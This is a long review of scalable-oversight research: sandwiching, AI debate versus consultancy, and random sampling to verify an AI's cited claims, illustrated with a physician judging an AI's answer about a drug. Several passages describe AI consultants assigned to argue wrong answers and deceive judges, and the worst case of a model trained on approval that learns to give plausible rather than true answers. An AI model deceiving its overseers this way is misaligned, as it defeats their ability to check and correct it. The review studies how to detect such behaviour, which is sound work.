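Twenty minutes of research on each question did not raise people's scores above what they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. Seeing that answer did not clearly help them either, since the ten people who never saw it did about as well. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and their scores varied widely. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

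On average, people also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, though the research should have exposed the error. People did move further towards right answers than towards wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' notes suggest how it happened. One became certain of a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Others seem to have grown more confident whenever they confirmed part of the AI's reasoning. In one Lojban question, the AI's answer depended on the difference between a word for crying and a word for screaming. Participants could confirm that difference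 by looking up both words, but the right translation might depend on something else in the sentence.

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but usually not much. Suppose people who research an answer find a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, think they have found one for 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident should end up 78% confident if they find nothing and 43% confident if they find a contradiction. Across all the wrong answers, their confidence should average about 71%. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes become surer of a wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers should fall, whereas in this study it rose.

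Some of the rise may have come from participants deferring to the AI after trying to judge a question themselves. One participant did not understand a legal question even after researching it, and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This participant had given up on judging the question and relied on the AI's record instead, rather than misreading any evidence. That was reasonable because the AI was right three times in four.

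The instructions may also have contributed. Recchia and colleagues asked the first 67 participants to spend any leftover time checking specific claims in the AI's answer, which could have led them to collect support for it. The other 39 did not get this instruction and earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers also rose.

The guiding questions did not help. Among the first 67 participants, people who received them did slightly worse than those who did not (72% against 74%). Across both groups of participants, people who received the questions accepted wrong answers just as readily as those who did not, and accepted right answers less readily. Experts who reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% of the questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction. A physician who asks an AI how to check its answer may get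 similar guidance, because if the model has missed the important point, the checks it suggests may miss it too.

The order of the steps could matter more than the guidance. In the second study, everyone in the main groups read the AI's answer before doing any research. If a person does the research first and is right 73% of the time, and an AI is right 75% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, they will agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. When they disagree, the AI will be right only 53% of the time. Comparing their answers would not raise the person's accuracy, but it would show them which answers to doubt and where to spend more time or call a specialist.

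Real mistakes are more closely related than this because some questions are hard for everyone, so agreement would be weaker evidence. But one of Bowman's participants noticed that asking for facts before an answer kept them from "believing false answers the assistant could have provided". In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer did not show the same pattern of doing better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

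### Stronger models and other kinds of work

Both of Recchia's studies used models from 2023, and newer ones are harder to improve on. In OpenEvidence's tests, Claude Fable 5 got only two of 660 licensing-style medical questions wrong. To do better than always deferring on questions like those, a person would have to correct its wrong answers at more than 300 times the rate at which they rejected its right ones. Questions about a whole literature leave more room for human judgement because current systems often miss relevant studies, but people find such omissions the hardest kind of error to notice.

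The two-option questions made success easier than it would be in practice, because a participant who rejected a wrong answer was left with the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, which did not limit people to two options, those who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9% of the time.

Most participants were also not professionals in the fields they were judging. Of the 116 people in Recchia's second study, 16 had worked or studied in medicine and ten in law. Neither background significantly predicted how well people did, but each was relevant to only some of the 48 questions, so this is weak evidence of how a surgeon would do on questions about surgery. Recchia and colleagues accept that experts might show less confirmation bias.

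Researchers have since used sandwiching with stronger models, but on a different kind of task. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether non-experts could get a model to write a professional specification for a website. Their system broke the job into small choices, and users could pick an option or say they did not know or did not care. With GPT-5, the finished documents met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation.

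Another language model simulated most of the "non-experts" in that experiment. The task also differs from judging research because the user is the authority on what the website should do. Asking people to make small choices can bring out what they already want, but it cannot enable a physician to say which drug works better.

People who supervise newer AI systems still make mistakes like those in Recchia's second study. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing software. Like the freelancers, they did a good deal of checking and were reassured by it. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

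Results were more encouraging in legal review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for reviewing default judgments, which courts issue against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. The AI alone did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement they had to check. Reviewers who used the AI generally did better than both, and caught most of its mistakes.

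The format of the task probably helped, because a reviewer who takes one legal requirement at a time knows what to look for and can compare the AI's answer with the case documents. A physician could use a similar list to check whether each trial an AI cites had a comparison group and enough patients over 75, but could not use it to check trials the AI left out.

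## Debate: judges who hear two AIs disagree

A checklist helps a physician examine the trials an AI cites, but someone else has to name the trials it left out. A second AI could name them if it had a reason to look. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them, so each AI can win by finding what the other got wrong or omitted.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.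 The person might never have thought of the passport, but can judge each point once an AI has raised it.

### A debate about drug A

Suppose one AI tells a physician that drug A is better than drug B for elderly patients because 130 of 200 studies favour it. A second AI replies that the first has missed 60 studies that favour drug B, and links to the largest. The first AI objects that the patients in that study were too young to count as elderly. The second quotes a table from the study showing that their average age was 81. The physician has read none of the 260 studies, but can open this one and check the age in a minute or two.

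The argument has shrunk from a whole literature to one number in one paper. The physician has also learned that 60 studies were missing.

Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how far debate can narrow a disagreement. In the case of drug A, the first AI says that 130 of the 200 studies favour the drug, and the second says that this is false. The first must then give separate counts for papers 1 to 100 and papers 101 to 200. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and the second AI says which. They split that half in the same way, and after at most eight rounds they disagree about a single paper. The physician reads that paper in half an hour, instead of spending 100 hours on all 200.

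The paper compares the judge to a computer program with limited time. It can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class computer scientists believe is much larger. This is only an analogy, since people are less reliable than programs and real AIs do not debate perfectly.

The halving method is less useful for the physician's actual question. If the second AI exposes one misclassified paper, the count falls from 130 to 129, which proves the first AI wrong but barely weakens the case for drug A. Irving and colleagues recognise this difficulty with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. They suggest debaters state how confident they are in each point, so an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

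An AI also cannot point to a study it has not found. In the comparison with Cochrane reviews, the three chatbots together missed about a quarter of the studies. If two debaters search the same way, neither will mention the studies their searches miss, and the physician may take this as a sign that nothing is missing.

### Stories the judge could not read

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Consultancy resembles ordinary use of an AI, as when a physician asks about drug A, reads the reply and asks follow-up questions. But in most experiments the researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one.

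*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this design. The judge starts at even odds, as in a debate. The design also represents a worst case, in which developers have trained an AI on the approval of people who cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, and the AI has learned to give plausible answers.

Their questions came from QuALITY, the collection of questions about stories that Bowman's participants had answered with five minutes to look at the text. These judges could not open the story. The debaters and consultants, who had read it, were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were word for word.

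Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They saw an average of 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy, but a dishonest consultant could choose what to leave out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant that an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote.

Debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the failures, the honest debater did not use important evidence well, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Better debaters and more patient judges might have avoided many of these mistakes.

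When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 supplied less useful evidence than the humans did and was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for right answers.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. For each turn, their system generated 16 versions of the argument and picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference.

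In experiments with language models as judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. A consultant has no opponent to contradict it, which may also be why GPT-4o's explanations pulled medical students towards its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

The human judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident in about 65% of the debates, and right in 94% of those. Their overall accuracy of 88% implies that they were right in about 77% of the rest.

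### How a story differs from a literature

Experiments that hide a story from the judge are the closest laboratory match to an unread literature. The judge must decide what the text shows after seeing only the parts that someone else has selected. For a physician, 3.5% of 200 papers would be about seven papers.

But the debaters, like Bowman's model, had the complete text. The questions also had clear answers, because Michael's team used only those on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed. Specialists who had read all 260 studies, however, might still disagree about drug A.

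Quotations are also weaker evidence about a research literature than about a story. What happens in a story is settled by its text, so a certified quotation settles the point, provided the debater has not left out the context. A certified quotation from a trial report confirms the report's wording, but the trial itself may be weak. The second AI can point out the weakness and the first can defend the trial, but the physician then has to judge an argument about methods.

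Even this weaker kind of evidence matters, because without certified quotations a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work when debaters have to quote from published research.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the benefit of debate depends on hiding a text from the judge. The judges were language models, and they answered nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering alone. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate had little or no benefit over answering alone.

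Debate therefore seems to have helped with the stories largely because the debaters found the right passages. This is encouraging for physicians, who also lack the text and would benefit if two AIs competed to find the studies that matter. But judges that read the hidden article did better than those that heard a debate about it, so debate is a poor substitute for reading when there is time.

### Claims about science

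The stories were fictional, so the judges had no prior opinion about the answers, whereas a physician may already prefer drug A. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who did have opinions about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued one side or both, citing sources.

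| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Accuracy fell slightly overall after consultancy, but there were larger changes in both directions. People gave up the right answer in about half of the 140 sessions where they started with it and the consultant argued for the wrong one. People with mainstream views lost 7.5 points on average after consultancy, while sceptics gained 5.0. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

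These claims are closer to a physician's question than the stories are, but experts had checked each one against a journal article. The debaters argued about what the evidence shows on a single point. No participant had to decide whether a set of studies was complete.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in all. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each question, people chose between a true statement and a plausible false one, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

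Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a change that could easily be chance. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it began with more misconceptions than the consultancy group. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the final 9-point gap between them could also be chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

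After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people a different question on the same topic. Someone who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The result gives a physician who follows a debate about drug A in patients over 75 little reason to assume that the debate has improved their judgement about patients with kidney disease.

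The best result came from combining several people's answers. When the researchers grouped participants and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting explains only part of that rise, since individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after a debate. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, as people who talked the question over after reading the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A tumour board could use this method by having its members write down their verdicts before they talk.

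Judges can also choose a side for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that the style of an argument and the order of the speakers shifted people's verdicts, whether or not the favoured side was right.

### When the judge is a weaker AI

A hospital that cannot spare people to judge debates might give the job to a cheaper AI. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that change was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that the stronger judges probably had many of the facts already, so a debate could add little and could lower their accuracy.

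Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found clearer benefits in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second AI, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was right.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three pairs, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher after hearing both the first AI and the critic than after hearing the first AI alone, although in one of these the gain fell to 7 points under simpler instructions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

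The critic helped only in pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. In one pair where the critic didn't help, the judge checked the solution for itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in at most 31% when it had one, which resembles automation bias in people.

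The difference in tasks may explain why this study and Carro's disagree. A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, but it has to know or look up whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. A physician's question about drug A falls in between, because the physician can check an objection that points to a particular paper but not one that only asserts that the literature favours drug B.

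Elasky's critic was also free to agree. In an ordinary debate the second AI always objects, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Suppose a critic with a free choice objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Before reading the critic's reasons, a physician who is 80% confident in an answer should become 90% confident if the critic agrees and 40% confident if it objects.

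Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. For a physician, this would mean asking another AI once to check the answer and say whether it agrees.

### Compared with accepting the AI's answer

Most of the evidence for debate comes from comparisons with a consultant that was wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues call this a weak baseline. A physician's AI tool is usually right, so it would be fairer to compare debate with accepting everything the tool says.

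The published results allow a rough version of this comparison. In Rahman's study, people ended with the right answer in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for it, and in 37% of those in which it argued for the wrong one. If an AI is right with probability p, then

accuracy with consultancy = 0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

In Michael's study, dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, which implies that they were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. In a debate, one side always defends the right answer, so the judge's accuracy does not depend on the chance of getting an honest consultant.

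| AI is right | Accept every answer | COVID-19 claims: consultancy | COVID-19 claims: debate | Stories: consultancy | Stories: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% | 74% | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 82% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% | 85% | 84% |

Debate is by far the best choice when the AI is right half the time. Its advantage disappears once the AI is right 70% of the time on the COVID-19 claims, and about 84% of the time on the stories. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would do best to accept every answer, and they would do better questioning one AI than judging a debate between two.

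The table is based on the assumption that an AI's own mistakes are as easy to notice as the wrong answers researchers assign to it, but assigned errors, like planted ones, are probably easier to catch. It also doesn't account for the fact that people would defer more to a consultant they knew was usually right.

Two of the studies contain more direct evidence for deference. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people scored 88% after a debate. They would have done better by copying the answers of a language model that could read the stories, which answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly. Five of the models that Carro and colleagues used as judges scored between 85% and 93% before seeing any debate, while people scored 57.6% after a debate. Recchia's participants, who read arguments for both answers before questioning the model, also did no better than if they had always deferred to it.

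Kenton and colleagues came closer to real use by looking separately at cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article. On these questions, the judges were more accurate after hearing one AI than after hearing a debate. They rejected the AI's wrong answers much more often in a debate, but also rejected more of its right ones. Debate therefore reduces overreliance and increases underreliance, which helps only if wrong answers are common or especially harmful.

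A physician could limit the harm by keeping the AI's answer unless a debate leaves them confident that it is wrong. Khan's judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of debates, and right in 94% of those. If these figures were the same whether the AI was right or wrong, this rule would correct 61% of the AI's wrong answers and overturn 4% of its right ones. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise to nearly 93%.

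The same rule does much worse with Carro's figures. Of the people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, only 74% were right, so the rule would help only with an AI that is right less than 74% of the time. One likely reason is that Khan's debaters could show certified quotations, while Carro's had no source text to quote from. A physician who has two AIs debate should therefore ask both for quotations and links, and open the papers their disagreement depends on before overriding either.

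## Checking a random sample of an AI's claims

A physician who asks a single AI about drug A, with no opponent to tell them which sources to open, can still check some of the 200 cited statements against their sources and use the results to decide whether to accept the answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many such checks a person needs and how much confidence a run of passed checks justifies.

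Zhang and colleagues take the idea from interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier could never produce the prover's argument itself, but it can ask for details and check them. In the classical theory, the verifier is a program that carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues replace the program with a person who has little time, gets tired and sometimes misreads a page.

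### Accepting only after enough checks pass

In the main example, an AI draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. For each check, they draw a requirement at random, ask the AI for the relevant entries, and compare these with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check adds to a running total of evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule when the total reaches a level they set in advance. If time runs out first, they reject it, though this does not show that the schedule has a conflict.

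A rule for deciding whether to accept an AI's claims has to be both sound and complete. It is sound if people who follow it will rarely accept a false claim, however the AI defends it. It is complete if they will usually accept a true claim from an honest AI. Accepting every claim is complete but not sound, and rejecting every claim is the reverse.

The checks must be random because otherwise nobody can say how likely they are to find an error. An AI that had misreported 20 papers could steer the physician towards the other 180. A physician choosing by instinct would also tend to overlook some kinds of error. Users of AVA, the World Bank tool, mostly opened citations for claims that were surprising or contained a number, so they would usually have missed a false claim that was neither surprising nor numerical. If the physician numbers the statements from 1 to 200 and picks with a random-number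 generator, each is equally likely to be checked, however plausible it sounds. The physician has to settle the list beforehand so that the AI cannot change it during the conversation.

### Two hundred statements about drug A

Suppose that 10% of the AI's 200 statements misreport their sources. A randomly chosen statement is then correct with probability 0.9, and the chance that 29 in a row are correct is

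0.9^29 = 0.047

If 10% of the statements are wrong, a physician who checks 29 of them has less than a 5% chance of seeing no error. That number allows for the same statement being picked twice. Without repeats, 27 checks are enough. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, each statement that passes multiplies the evidence by 1/0.9, and 29 passes bring it just above 20, the level that keeps the risk of accepting a bad answer below 5%.

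Ten per cent is a plausible error rate even for human authors. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 references in medical writing. Authors had misreported or misused the source in 16.9% of cases. In 8.0% of all cases the error was serious, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

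The physician will also overlook some errors. If they miss 30% of the errors in the statements they check, each check exposes an error with probability 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, and they need 42 checks, since 0.93^42 is also 0.047. Physicians may prefer to use some checks on statements that look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this, but their guarantee relies only on the random share. If half of the checks are random and the physician misses nothing, they need 59 checks instead of 29.

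Now suppose only one of the 200 statements is wrong, but the conclusion depends on it. A physician who checks n of them at random misses the error with probability (200 − n)/200. To bring this down to 5%, they have to check 190.

Checking more statements takes more time and also makes the physician more likely to reject a correct answer. A check can fail on a correct statement because the AI points to the wrong page or the physician misreads the right one, and under the rule the physician then rejects the whole answer. If 1% of checks on correct statements fail this way, an answer with no errors passes n checks with probability 0.99^n.

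| What is wrong with the answer | Checks needed | Time, at three minutes each | Chance that a faultless answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 statements | 29 | 1.5 hours | 75% |
| 20 statements, and the reader misses 30% of errors | 42 | 2 hours | 66% |
| 1 statement | 190 | 9.5 hours | 15% |

Soundness therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and completeness sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no number of checks meets both targets, and the physician needs checks that are easier or more revealing.

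The rule also often rejects answers that are good but imperfect. An answer with 5% of its statements wrong would pass all 29 checks only 23% of the time. Someone who wants to estimate how reliable an answer is, rather than decide whether to accept it, can check the whole sample and count the errors.

### When the conclusion rests on one study

Random checks are bad at finding a rare error. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks only one, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the conflict. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need 332 passes, more than three times the number of requirements, because random draws often repeat requirements. Carefully checking each requirement once would show whether the schedule breaks any.

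Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this problem. A random test for the product of two large tables of numbers catches any mistake at least half the time, even one in a single entry, so five independent tests all miss it at most 1 time in 32. The test works because it combines all the entries, so one wrong entry can change the result. A misreported trial in a literature review doesn't affect the other 199 statements, so the physician can find it only by checking that trial.

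Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how confident a person should be in a whole document after checking part of it and finding no errors. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 50% chance that the answer about drug A is free of errors, then checks 29 different statements. Finding no errors raises their confidence to about 96% if the only other possibility was that 20 statements were wrong, but to only 54% if it was that one statement was wrong.

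Padding an answer with accurate but unimportant references can make it more likely to pass a random check and make a pass less informative. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, a reader starts out 50% confident that a document of ten claims has no errors rather than two. Five checks that find no error raise that confidence to 82%. If the document has 80 claims and the possible number of errors is still two, the same five checks raise it to only 53%. To reach 80%, the reader has to check five of the ten claims but 40 of the 80. The researchers confirmed the pattern with documents they assembled from claims already labelled true or false. They assumed that the checker never errs.

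Sampling measures how reliably the AI reports studies in general, but it does little to protect a conclusion that rests on one study. The physician should therefore check decisive statements separately. To find them, they can ask whether the conclusion would still hold if the AI had reported a given large trial wrongly, and repeat this for each large trial. If the answer depends on a single trial of 6,000 people over 75, the physician should open that paper whether or not it is in the random sample. They should also assess how the researchers ran the trial, since these checks only show whether the AI reported it accurately.

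*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends using both kinds of selection at companies that let AI do their research. Auditors would test whether people still understand the work, choosing some projects for their importance and others at random. If a quarter of projects failed, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The physician should likewise keep the results from hand-picked and random statements separate, because errors among the hand-picked ones don't show how common errors are in the rest.

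### What a person has to look at

All of these figures hold only if the physician compares the AI's statement with the source. Asking the AI to explain the statement is quicker but a poor substitute. Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify, list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and none of these tests clearly showed that explanations helped people and AI together do better than either alone. In the other five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and each time the person and AI together did better than either alone.

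Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way through and draws the path, a person can check whether the path crosses a wall. If the AI instead says which of three exits is nearest, they predict that drawing the path to that exit would not help, because the person also needs to see the shortest paths to the other two. A claim that the research as a whole favours drug A is hard to check for the same reason. Even if the AI shows the studies behind its conclusion, a physician still cannot see what other studies there were to find.

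Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, directly compared explanations with sources. They gave 80 people different kinds of help from ChatGPT or passages from Wikipedia, and asked them to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
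| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People did worse with a convincing wrong explanation than with no help. Overall, people who read explanations were right 74% of the time, but always accepting ChatGPT's answer would have made them right 78% of the time. Those who read the passages did about as well (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. Adding the explanation to the passages seems to have made the passages less effective at protecting people from wrong answers, although the difference was not statistically significant. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers.

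These results show roughly how much the number of checks depends on the reader. Someone who missed errors as often as the people who saw only explanations would need 85 checks of the answer about drug A, while someone who missed them as often as the people who saw only the passages would need 54. Neither could use the strict rule, because both groups also misjudged many of ChatGPT's correct claims, so readers like them would nearly always reject a faultless answer. A physician who compares one sentence with one paper should do much better, but nobody has measured how much.

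Zhang and colleagues did not measure it either. Their 2026 simulations used language models instead of people in both roles. The verifier could ask any question and applied no evidence threshold, so the simulations did not test the proposed rule. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. One possible reason is that Haiku challenged only what it partly understood, as a physician might in an unfamiliar field.

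Splitting an argument into small checks can also hide a fault that no single check would reveal. William Saunders and colleagues (2020) at the research organisation Ought had experts read film reviews and make true or false claims about them. The experts broke the argument for each claim into steps and supported the steps with short quotations, and another expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw one step, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step looked valid to its judges.

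The method could detect some bad arguments, but judges gave the same step widely different ratings, and the verdict depended on how the researchers combined them. Under one reasonable rule, the method accepted nine of 25 false claims and rejected 12 of 24 true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. For example, one argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting steps established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was pleased because of its artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which could not show that something was missing.

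### Studies that are on no list

A random sample of the AI's 200 statements cannot include the 60 studies it missed. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) calls such omissions "ignorance bias" and distinguishes them from wrongly rejecting a paper, because the reviewer never considered the missing papers. Missing evidence also makes answers less accurate. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT was right about 80% of claims when the retrieved passages contained everything it needed, and about 68% when they did not.

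Experts can partly test whether an AI has missed papers by checking whether it found the ones they already know. Suppose a geriatrician lists ten relevant trials, and the AI found 200 of the 260 that exist. If the ten were a random selection, the AI would have all of them only about 7% of the time, so the test would probably reveal that it had missed some. But people tend to remember famous trials. If the AI finds 95% of those, it will have all ten about 60% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the AI finds well-known papers, but much weaker evidence that it finds the rest.

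People who design database searches use a version of this test called relative recall. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes a test of three search filters on 1,456 trials that earlier reviews had included. The best filter found 98% of the trials but missed at least one in 19 of the 105 reviews, including ten in one review. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the physician's question.

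AI research agents do much worse and vary more. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven agents to find the 19 papers behind an expert review of how calcium binds to a heart protein. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found 53.7% of them on average, but individual runs with the same instructions ranged from 37% to 74%, so a physician who tests one run learns little about the next. Missing a paper is not always a fault, since *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) shows that human authors regularly cite papers that are not about their topic.

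The papers that a search misses can also show how to improve it. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, repeatedly revised its search until it found more of the records already known to be relevant. The revised search still missed about one in seven, mostly older papers that did not use the field's current vocabulary and papers that avoided its standard terms. A physician who notices that the missing trials all use "geriatric" where the AI searched for "elderly" can ask for a new search.

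The other remedy is an independent search, which can find papers that nobody thought to name. *Modular literature review*, which describes a method for reviewing evidence on health policy, reports that 29 extra searches found four records the reviewers had probably missed. One study's abstract did not mention the relevant outcome, and a reviewer had rejected another study by mistake. The reviewers also asked an international panel of experts about gaps, but every study the panel suggested was already in the review.

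Researchers can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many studies both missed, but the estimate depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two models to a review of ways to prevent blockage in bile-duct stents, the small tubes that hold a duct open. One model gave an estimate of 82 missing articles and the other 127. Drug A leads by 130 studies to 70, so 82 missing studies would reverse the count only if at least 72 of them favoured drug B, and 127 would do so only if at least 94 did.

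If a search finds even one relevant study that the AI omitted, the AI's answer is incomplete, and the physician can then judge whether that study would change the conclusion. If the search finds nothing new, that is stronger evidence that the answer is complete the more the search differs from the AI's own. A medical librarian who uses another database and follows the references in recent trials may find papers that a second chatbot would miss for the same reasons as the first.
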